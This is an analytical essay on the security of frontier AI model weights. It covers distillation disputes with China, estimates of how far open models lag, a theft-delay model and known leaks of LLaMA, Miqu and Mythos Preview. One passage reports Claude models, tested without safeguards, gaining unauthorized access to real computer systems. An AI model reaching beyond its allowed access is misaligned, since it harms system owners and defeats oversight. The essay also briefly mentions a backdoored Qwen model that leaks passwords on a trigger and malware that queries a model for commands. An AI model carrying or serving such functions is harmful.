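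The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this means awareness, not direction, and SecureWorld adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state involvement. Whether the state directed the distillation matters a great deal for blame and sanctions, but less for what the state can do, because it can use Chinese models either way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military has already used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

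China rejected the charges the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry said the charges had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

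The claim that everybody distils is true, but the accusation concerns fake accounts, stolen payment cards and breaches of the sellers' terms. The ministry denied it without giving details. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation with comment from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes a similar awkwardness in the ministry's July statement on Kimi K3, which denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. China has a stronger case on the law. Anthropic itself has asked Congress to clarify that such campaigns are illegal, which suggests the question isn't settled.

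### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure a lag by counting the months between the date a leading model first reached a given score on a set of tests and the date a follower matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* page has newer results on hacking skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and an assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), calculates the lag on a popular commercial index. Amodei has given his own estimate for American and Chinese models.

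| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, hacking skills only | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same, on AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, five fields | About 8 months |
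| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, commercial index | 3.4 months |
| Amodei | American and Chinese models | 6 to 12 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because the tests differ. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the commercial index, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can practise on them. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosts that may run open models badly.

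The estimates also apply to different countries. A government with no AI industry, such as North Korea's, has to rely on models that others publish, so the open-weight figures apply to it. China can also use models that its companies keep private. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to withhold their best models. If they do, the open-weight lag will grow for everyone else without any change in China's position.

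All the measured lags start from the day the leading model became public. To find how far a state is behind the models a company has in its laboratory, add the time the company uses a model before selling it.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much weaker the follower is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the commercial index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Fable 5 scored 60. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its own index at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the field speeds up, the same four-month lag means a larger difference in ability.

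The gap shows no clear trend. AISI's range for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI earlier measured an average of 3 months on its general index, slightly less than its figure for 2026. Its October estimate for hacking is at the top of AISI's range.

### How much of the catching up is independent

These lags reflect all the ways rivals catch up, including distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, so they don't show how fast China would catch up without those three. If better methods still halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, the past rate that RAND reported, a rival with equally good methods but a quarter of the computing power would match a given model after roughly 16 months. The measured lags are half that or less. The rival may have more than a quarter of the computing power, methods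 may be improving faster than they used to, or distillation may be making up the difference, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate these explanations.

Anthropic believes the American lead would be 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic wants those policies, but the calculation above makes its scenario look less far-fetched. It also suggests that distillation is a result of the chip shortage as well as a way around it, since Anthropic says distilling on this scale itself takes advanced chips.

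### What the lag limits, and what it doesn't

Protecting or withholding weights can keep a capability from a rival for no longer than the rival's catch-up time, so any estimate of what withholding achieves when theft is also possible depends heavily on that time. If a developer finishes a model in January and a rival would reach the same level in July, perfect security denies the rival that level for six months. A theft in March would get the rival there four months early, while a theft in August would gain it nothing on that model.

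The limit applies to each model separately, so a developer that keeps improving can stay six months ahead for years. The value of that lead depends on how people use it. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. A rival that reaches the same capability half a year later finds fewer bugs left to exploit. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to make such fixes.

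Even a short lag in models also leaves a gap in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If two countries have equally good models but one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that country can serve more of its companies, search more software for flaws and run more of the experiments that lead to the next model.

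The Huawei figure overstates China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also use American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on them in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American prosecutors have also charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. An intelligence service needs few chips, so for espionage a home-grown model six months behind may be good enough.

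## If a state can steal weights anyway, does withholding them achieve anything?

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published a letter defending the release of model weights. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of weights, through its Llama models. Zuckerberg rejected calls to keep models closed so that China could not get them, writing that this approach "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", as Time reported. He argued that China is good at espionage, that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent the theft. If models were closed, he wrote, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best ones, while start-ups and universities went without.

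The investor Marc Andreessen had made a cruder version of the point that March. He called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that the government must therefore nationalise OpenAI immediately. According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024), he wasn't serious about nationalisation and wanted to show that OpenAI's secrecy was foolish. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its intellectual property. But if OpenAI's secrets are valuable and badly guarded, that is just as much a reason to guard them better.

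Both sides of this argument have money at stake. Pablo Chavez, who used to run public policy for Google Cloud, points out that OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its models, while Meta builds models into its own products and doesn't want to depend on a supplier. He also says the two sides disagree about whether Chinese hackers can still be kept out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the United States and its allies could do it, while Zuckerberg assumed the hackers were already in.

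### The argument in full

Zuckerberg's letter leaves some steps unstated. With those filled in, the case against withholding weights is:

1. Several states can steal the weights of a leading closed model.
2. They can do it soon after the developer finishes the model, while it is still ahead.
3. Developers can't prevent this at a price they could bear.
4. The states that can steal weights are also the main danger, so keeping the model from everyone else prevents little harm.
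5. Start-ups, universities and friendly governments would gain a lot from the weights, and access over a network is a poor substitute.

If all five are true, withholding weights hurts friendly users and barely slows hostile ones.

States can get into companies like these, as the intrusions at Microsoft and F5 showed. Nobody has shown that a state can also get a terabyte out, so Zuckerberg's claim that theft is easy goes further than the public record. His claim about the companies' security is better supported. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3 more than two years after his letter, and that level would not stop a capable state.

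But his claim that closing models "will not work" is a prediction about what companies could do, and the evidence for it is weaker. RAND thought the hardest security measures might take five years, and a company has a reason to start on them only if it expects to keep its weights private. The prediction could therefore come true because people believed it and companies never started that work.

The claims about speed and about who poses the danger get less attention, and most of the argument depends on them.

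### How many months withholding buys

Suppose a developer finishes a model and keeps the weights. A particular state gets the same capability when it steals the weights or when it catches up by its own work or distillation, whichever comes first. Let T be the catch-up time in months and h the theft hazard per month, and assume for now that h stays constant. After t months, the chance that the state has not yet stolen the weights is

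e^(−ht)

Adding up this chance over every moment from 0 to T gives the average delay in months:

D = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

If the developer had published the weights, the delay would have been zero, so D measures what withholding achieves against this state.

Most estimates put followers about six months behind the leading American models, and Dario Amodei's goes up to twelve, so the table uses both figures. The hazards are assumptions, because nobody outside the intelligence services has the data to estimate them.

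| Catch-up time | Assumed theft hazard per month | Chance of theft before catch-up | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 26% | 5.2 months |
| 6 months | 20% | 70% | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 95% | 1.9 months |
| 12 months | 5% | 45% | 9.0 months |
| 12 months | 20% | 91% | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 50% | Over 99% | 2.0 months |

(The hazard here is a continuous rate. A rate of 50 percent a month means a 39 percent chance of theft in the first month, because the rate applies only to the cases where the weights are still safe.)

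Withholding weights can be worthwhile even when theft is likely. If a state needs six months to catch up and the hazard of theft is 20 percent a month, it will probably steal the weights before it catches up. Withholding them still delays it by 3.5 months on average, compared with six months under perfect security. The average delay would fall to one month only if the hazard were about 100 percent a month. At that rate, a state would typically have the weights within a month of the developer finishing them, and no public evidence suggests that any state is that quick.

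The table also shows that better security delays rivals most when the developer has a long lead. If rivals need twelve months to catch up, cutting the monthly hazard of theft from 20 to 5 percent adds 4.5 months of delay. If they need six, it adds only 1.7 months. If the hazard stays at 50 percent, extending the lead from six months to twelve adds about three days.

An intruder also needs time to copy the file, which the formula ignores. If copying takes c months, and c is less than T, the average delay becomes

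D = c + (1 − e^(−h(T − c))) / h

A cap of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data makes a one-terabyte model take about three months to copy. With a catch-up time of six months, the cap raises the average delay from 3.5 to 5.3 months at a hazard of 20 percent, and from 1.9 to 4.6 months at 50 percent. So the cap adds the most delay against the states that are best at getting in. These figures don't include the chance that the security team catches the intruder during those three months.

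If the monthly hazard of theft is unknown, the expected delay from withholding weights is the average of the delays at each possible hazard, not the delay at the average hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 5 or 50 percent, and the state would need six months to catch up without theft. The average of the two delays is 3.5 months, while the average hazard, 27.5 percent, would give a delay of only 2.9 months. Uncertainty about theft is therefore a weaker reason to give up on secrecy than it looks, because the hazard might be low.

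### A thief who can wait

The constant hazard is the least realistic part of the model. A new AI model may be safer at first, while a foreign service works out where the copies are, and less safe once the developer has sent copies to several cloud hosts. But a spy who is already inside could take the weights on the day training ends. If there is a one in three chance that the state has such a spy, the average delay from withholding the weights falls by a third. With a hazard of 5 percent a month and a catch-up time of six months, it falls from 5.2 to 3.5 months.

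A state with access to a company's weights may also choose to wait before stealing them. If the theft is likely to be detected, the state may get only one chance and will want to use it on the best model. But it could lose access while it waits, because companies fix security flaws and employees change jobs. Suppose the chance of losing access is 10 percent each month. The state then has a 53 percent chance of still having access after six months, so waiting that long makes sense only if the later model is worth nearly twice as much to it as the current one.

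A model that could find weaknesses in widely used encryption would easily pass that test. If states wait, ordinary models are therefore safer than the table suggests and the most dangerous ones are less safe. This part of Zuckerberg's argument is stronger than it first appears, because a patient spy would use his one chance on the models that developers most want to withhold. A spy who expects to copy the files unnoticed doesn't have to choose and can take every model.

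### Everybody who isn't a capable state

The model covers a single state, and a state that steals weights usually keeps them to itself. Publishing them gives every government, criminal gang and individual with a suitable computer access on the same day. Most of these could never have stolen the weights, so their theft hazard is practically zero and withholding delays them by the whole catch-up time.

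Suppose that 100 groups want to misuse a model, and that three of them are hostile states with a theft hazard of 50 percent a month. With a catch-up time of six months, withholding the weights delays those three by 1.9 months on average and the other 97 by six months. The average delay across all 100 groups is 5.9 months, so theft barely reduces it. But that average counts each group equally, and the three states might do more damage than all the others together.

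Which groups matter depends on the danger. A method for decrypting old messages is useful mainly to someone who has recorded a lot of them, usually an intelligence service, so Zuckerberg's assumption that the thieves are the main threat is about right there. It is wrong for help with biological weapons, which a small group might use and most governments have strong reasons to avoid. Time quotes an objection to another part of Zuckerberg's letter that also applies here, which is that attackers need to get lucky only once, and a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people.

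Groups that can't train a leading model themselves have to wait until somebody publishes a model as good as the withheld one, so for them T depends on what the most open developers do. If one company withholds a model and another publishes its equal two months later, withholding has delayed all these groups by two months, however good the first company's security was.

Criminals and individuals are also likely to handle the weights less carefully than an intelligence service would. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research which found that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss this.

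Meta itself hasn't treated theft as a sufficient reason to publish. In 2024 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it might not be safe to release a model openly if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). Earlier in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its model Muse Spark, citing safety. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of smaller models that can run on a laptop, along with an essay by Zuckerberg in favour of open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It also promised to release a version of Muse Spark openly (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*).

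China was no worse at espionage in 2026 than in 2024, so if the likelihood of theft were enough to justify publication, Meta should have published Muse Spark's weights straight away. Its decision not to do so makes sense if Meta was worried about people who could not have stolen them.

### What theft costs the thief

A state can simply download a published model, but to steal a withheld one it has to forgo other operations. In RAND's scheme, even a leading state gives top priority to only a handful of operations, so targeting an AI company leaves one fewer for weapons makers or foreign ministries. A state that gets caught can also expect sanctions and expulsions, and the victim will probably close the way in.

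Stolen weights go out of date, so the state also has to steal again every few months to keep up, risking exposure each time. If a developer publishes its weights, the state gets every new version for free, usually with instructions and the code to run it.

The need for secrecy also limits what the thief can do with the model. An intelligence service can't give it to thousands of companies, universities and army units without someone noticing where it came from. Nor can it use a public tender to hire contractors to help. Theft and publication therefore have quite different effects on a country's economy and armed forces, even if both give its intelligence service the same model.

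A stolen copy of the weights may leak further. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. In May 2017 hackers from North Korea, a much weaker state than the US, used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that shut down computers in British hospitals and many other organisations. If weights followed the same route, withholding them would still have kept them from most people for a time, but they would eventually have been published at a moment someone else chose, with no warning from the developer.

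### When the owner doesn't know

Secret theft may be worse than publication in one respect, because a government that believes its rivals lack a model will act on that belief. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is very good at finding security flaws for six months so that software companies can fix their products first. If a hostile state steals the model in the second week, it can search for the same flaws while the companies work as if they had six months. If the developer had published the model, the companies would have known to hurry and could have used it themselves.

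This is a good reason not to rely on the full lead. A software company that wants to be 90 percent sure of finishing its repairs before the theft has about two months if the monthly hazard is 5 percent, 16 days if it is 20 percent, and six days if it is 50 percent. A six-month plan would be far too slow in all three cases.

The risk of secret theft is a weak reason to publish the weights, because publication gives attackers the model on the first day. Secret theft is worse than publication only if the lack of warning delays repairs by longer than the attackers need to steal the model. For an organisation that takes years to replace its encryption, the few months between publication and theft may not matter much either way. It would gain more from being told to start early, which doesn't require publishing the model.

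### What states have done with published weights

Zuckerberg's argument also implies that publishing weights gives hostile states little they would not have had anyway. Chinese military researchers have described using published models in enough papers, patents and tenders to allow a partial test of that claim.

In the best-known example, from 2024, six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described ChatBIT, a tool that gathers intelligence and answers questions for military users. They built it on a Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The researchers said it outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but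 did not say how they defined performance or whether the tool had entered service.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT was compared with Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, using tests that score translations and summaries. ChatBIT could describe what the United States Army Research Laboratory works on, while Vicuna got it wrong. A model retrained on military dialogue ought to beat a general one on military questions, so the result doesn't show that ChatBIT was good at intelligence work. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to retrain ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is slightly unfair because Llama was already pre-trained, and retraining takes far less data. But a set that small is more likely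 to teach military vocabulary than new abilities.

Cheap retraining is a large part of the appeal. Cheung describes a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer. If W is the grid of weights in a layer, the retrained layer uses

W + BA

where B and A are much thinner grids, and the researchers train only these two. In a model the size of ChatBIT, W might have 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. If B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse, they have 80,000 weights between them, about 0.3 percent as many. A military institute with modest computers can therefore adapt a model that it could not have afforded to train.

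Both accounts say that the researchers used Llama 2, but the February 2023 release they describe was the first LLaMA, whose weights leaked. If ChatBIT's makers used that version, the best-known example of a state using published weights may actually involve leaked weights.

Staff at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, their aircraft scored 25 to 31 percent better with the combined system. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms maker, used the model to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police in Yueqing, a city in eastern China, studied its use for sorting reports and predicting where officers would be needed.

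Meta's licence forbade military use. The company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways of enforcing its terms once anyone could download the weights. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". A licence seems unlikely to do more against a foreign army, since legal action by an American company would not deter it.

These projects show that the PLA wanted American weights and used them, but not that it gained much. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) reviewed the PLA's articles, patents and procurement records. She warns that people who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. She found that the PLA had very likely recognised the technology's limits, and that it remained unclear how much the PLA would rely on it.

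She also found that the PLA and the arms industry had Chinese alternatives. A Norinco research institute applied for a patent on a model to help with every stage of intelligence work, to be built on ChatGLM, a published model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. An Academy of Military Science patent on news summaries lists Llama beside several Chinese models. Without Llama, the researchers would probably have used one of those, with somewhat worse results in 2023 and 2024.

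Since then, they have had even less need of American weights. Haver writes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found the same preference for domestic models in military procurement documents. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Domestic models have attractions besides performance. Haver quotes researchers at a Chinese police university who worried that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

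Russia appears to have used a Chinese model for hacking. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-emergency team found malicious software, called LameHug, in emails disguised as messages from a ministry. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking methods, records that the software sent requests to a published Qwen model, received commands to run on the victim's computer, and used them to collect documents. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the Ukrainian team attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The hackers used the model without downloading its weights. They reached it through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts published models and could in principle have cut them off.

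APT28 belongs to one of the few intelligence services that might be able to steal a leading model, but it used a free one for this job. That makes sense if the free model was good enough. A state has reason to steal weights only for work that published models can't do, so published and stolen weights probably serve different purposes. Publication makes routine work cheaper for every state.

No known case shows a state gaining an ability from published American weights that it could not have got from another published model. But the known cases are all public, and an intelligence service that had found a very valuable use for a published model would not reveal it in a journal or a tender.

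The Chinese evidence therefore supports Zuckerberg's conclusion more than his reason for it. China got models good enough for most military purposes while American companies kept their best ones closed, but nobody has shown that it did so by stealing weights. Chinese companies built the models, with some help from distillation, so the evidence better supports the argument that China would make such models anyway.

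### When the argument succeeds and when it fails

Withholding weights achieves least when an equally good model is already public or soon will be. T and the delay are then both close to zero, whether or not anyone steals the weights. This is usually true of small models that run on a laptop, so keeping one closed for security reasons tends to protect very little.

Withholding weights also achieves little when the danger comes from one or two states that could steal them within weeks. For this to be the case, the theft hazard must be very high or a spy must already be in place, and nobody else must be able to use the model to cause the same harm. A poorly guarded model that is useful mainly for espionage might meet these conditions. Even then, the developer can improve the model's security instead of publishing it, and publishing would make the feared loss certain.

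The argument that theft makes withholding pointless fails for a leading model that could help small groups do great harm. Nearly all of those groups lack the means to steal the model, so withholding it keeps it from them until other models catch up. The argument also fails, though less completely, when a developer has a long lead and reasonable security. With a twelve-month lead and a 5 percent chance of theft each month, a state would wait about nine months on average to get the model. The lead may be longest for a model that the developer uses only internally, because rivals can't distil it.

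Models that find security flaws are the hardest case because states are among the most dangerous users, rivals seem to catch up within about half a year, and defenders want the same tool. If the hazard of theft is 20 percent a month, withholding might delay a capable state by three and a half months on average, though there is a 10 percent chance that the theft comes in the first 16 days. The delay is worth having if software companies use it to repair their products, as the makers of Firefox did with Mythos Preview. If the developer locks the model away and nobody repairs anything, the state finds the same flaws a few months later.

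## Who can safely be given copies short of publication?

Developers that keep weights from the public still send copies to other organisations. Cloud companies need the weights to serve the model to their customers, and licensees, governments, evaluators and researchers sometimes ask for them too. Every recipient has staff and computers that the developer doesn't control. In both of the best-known leaks, someone the developer or its customer had trusted with the weights seems to have posted them online, with no theft by a state.

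| Recipient | Why it might need a copy | New people and systems around the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | It has the chips, and customers already keep their data there | Technicians, administrators and executives; the software that manages the host's servers |
| Overseas data centre | Faster answers for nearby customers; laws that keep data in the country | Local staff, and a government that can give them orders |
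| Licensee | Secrets it won't send to anyone else; sites that must work without a connection | Its IT staff and contractors; often an ordinary office network |
| Government | Work on classified networks, which don't connect to the developer | Cleared staff and contractors; foreign services that already target the agency |
| Evaluator | Tests of the model without its safeguards | A small staff and its test machines, which may run the most dangerous version |
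| Researcher | Study of the network's insides; retraining experiments | Students, colleagues and shared university computers |

### Hosts, customers and evaluators

Claude's weights are probably stored in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers this from the number of regions where the three companies offer the model, and argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. It guesses that there is a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three has a corporate espionage team able to steal the weights, and puts the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6 percent.

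Someone from Anthropic doubted that such teams exist or that executives would approve a theft. That seems right for now, because a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would frighten the others. But a state that recruited one of the host's technicians would not risk losing customers. The critic and Anthropic also disagreed about how many people could be recruited. The critic thought Anthropic's broad definition of an insider would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while Anthropic's side did not believe thousands of people at its partners had authorised access. Both could be right, because more people can reach a machine than have permission to read what is on it.

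The local government may be able to order staff at an overseas data centre to let officials in and forbid them to tell the developer. A developer can reduce this risk by serving only its older models there, but customers in that country would then get a worse product.

Some customers want copies because they don't trust hosts either. HD Moore, a security researcher at the company Dragos, planted traceable passwords and links in nearly two million requests to AI services, sending each secret only once, to one provider. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that attackers later used hundreds of the planted keys, some within hours, and that Moore found signs of compromise at at least three hosting companies. He thinks the intruders copied the requests where they entered the system, before they reached a model, so the test provides little evidence about whether those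 hosts could protect weights. But because of the leaks, he advises running models on one's own machines where possible. For a closed model, a customer can do that only if the developer hands over a copy, and the developer then has to trust the customer's security instead.

Evaluators often need a model without safeguards to test what it could do for a criminal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without safeguards for tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. These were failures of containment, not thefts of weights, but the fault was outside Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

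### LLaMA: a week from approval form to public download

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers had the computers to train or run large models, which had slowed work on problems such as bias and false statements. Meta invited people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories to apply, and granted access case by case. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research.

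On 3 March somebody posted a link to the LLaMA files on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was to a torrent, a download shared among many computers, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the model on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta sent takedown requests and at least one GitHub copy went offline, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports, but the torrent kept working.

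The leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant to trace leaks, according to Analytics India Magazine. Meta seemed to take no action over it in the first few days. Such a mark may deter a leaker or help a company sue one, but it can't bring the file back, and a leaker who knows about it can try to remove it.

Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers (Nellis, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). In a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. The number matters because if Meta approved 500 people and each had a one in 1,000 chance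 of posting the files, there was a 39 percent chance that at least one of them would. Most of the researchers had little to lose by posting the files, since they had paid nothing for the model and didn't work for Meta.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, said the leak put Meta in "the worst place of all", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Researchers without Meta's approval still couldn't use the model lawfully, while anyone willing to ignore the licence could get it. A failed attempt at limited distribution can therefore be worse than publication, because it gives the weights to the people the developer least wanted to have them and still excludes some people it would have trusted.

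States got LLaMA on the same day as everybody else, without spies or hackers, and ChatBIT may have been one result.

### Mistral: a customer's employee

Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and the same day a link appeared on 4chan. Nobody had announced the model. Users noticed that its prompt format was the one used by Mistral, a French company that publishes some of its models and sells others. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu-1-70b equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests, and in one test it came second only to GPT-4.

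Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2, to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, and Mistral had quantised it, rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model would run on smaller computers. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to take it down, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

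Mistral could joke about the leak because it published strong models anyway and Mensch said it had distributed this one "quite openly". A developer with a dangerous model couldn't treat a leak so lightly. Mistral's arrangement looks much safer than Meta's long list of academics, because it involved only a handful of paying companies that wanted to keep a good relationship. But a developer that vets a customer doesn't vet the customer's employees, and the employee who leaked the model may have had nothing at stake in the deal. Although the model's pre-training had finished about four months earlier, strangers still found it better than most of what they could download legally.

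People who download a leaked model also can't be sure what they have. Users of miqu-1-70b spent days guessing who had made it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model file's cryptographic signature before trusting it, because somebody may have altered the file and testing shows only how the model behaves. Leaked files seldom come with a signature from the real maker. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a back door in a published Qwen model that made it reveal passwords in response to a trigger.

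### Mythos Preview: a leak of access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 selected partner companies access to Mythos Preview. A small group in a private online chat gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had stolen from another supplier, the training-data company Mercor. The group entered through a system for outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

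Anthropic said it was investigating. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it when Bloomberg reported the case. Neither account mentions a theft of weights.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access, and that if a chat group had got in, China already had. His claim about China is a guess, and even if he is right, China would have had a login, not the file. Anthropic can also cancel a login once it discovers the misuse. Meta and Mistral had no such option, although in all three cases the people who broke the rules were outsiders with some legitimate access and no wish to work for a government.

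### What each extra copy adds

Suppose that each copy of a model has a 2 percent chance of leaking in a year, and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one of n copies leaks within y years is

1 − 0.98^(ny)

| Copies | Chance of a leak in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |

The 2 percent is an assumption, because nobody knows how many copies developers have handed out without trouble. Whether 33 percent is too much depends on how long the secret would have lasted anyway. If others will publish an equally good model in six months, sharing twenty copies cuts the average time before the public has the capability from 6 months to 5.4. If others will take twelve months, it cuts the average from 12 months to 9.9. Sharing an ordinary model with twenty partners is therefore a modest sacrifice when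 the developer's lead is short, but the loss grows with the lead.

Recipients also differ in risk, so an average hides the most important choice, which is whom to refuse. Twenty careful recipients, each with a 0.5 percent annual risk of theft, have a combined risk of 9.5 percent a year. Adding one careless recipient with a 10 percent risk nearly doubles the total, to 18.6 percent. In this example, refusing the careless recipient reduces the total slightly more than refusing all twenty careful ones.

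The formula holds only if leaks are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose that half of each copy's 2 percent risk comes from a possible flaw in one program that all twenty recipients use to run the model. A single event could then expose every copy, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 33 percent to about 19. Since one leaked copy does almost as much harm as twenty, this reduces the expected harm if the 1 percent estimate for the shared flaw is right. That estimate may be too low, because a flaw that opens twenty sites is more useful to an attacker than a flaw that opens one, so more people will look for it. If the flaw is found, the developer also has to withdraw the model from all twenty recipients until somebody fixes the program.

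Shared staff have a similar effect. If one maintenance company looks after ten data centres, the tenth copy brings few new people near the weights, but a spy on the company's staff can choose the worst-guarded site. Breaches can also be linked. The Mythos group used what hackers had stolen from one supplier to get in through another, so a developer that learns of one breach should raise its estimate of the risk at every other recipient. On the whole, these links make it safer to use a few hosts with many machines each than many hosts with a few, provided the few hosts protect the weights well.

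### Sharing the model without the file

A developer can give trusted users an API with deeper permissions. These users might see the probability the model assigned to each word, read the activity inside the network, retrain a private version or turn the safeguards off. Anthropic already offers the last of these without handing over the weights. Mythos 5, for vetted partners who defend critical software, has the same weights as Fable 5, the public model, but lacks Fable 5's additional safeguards.

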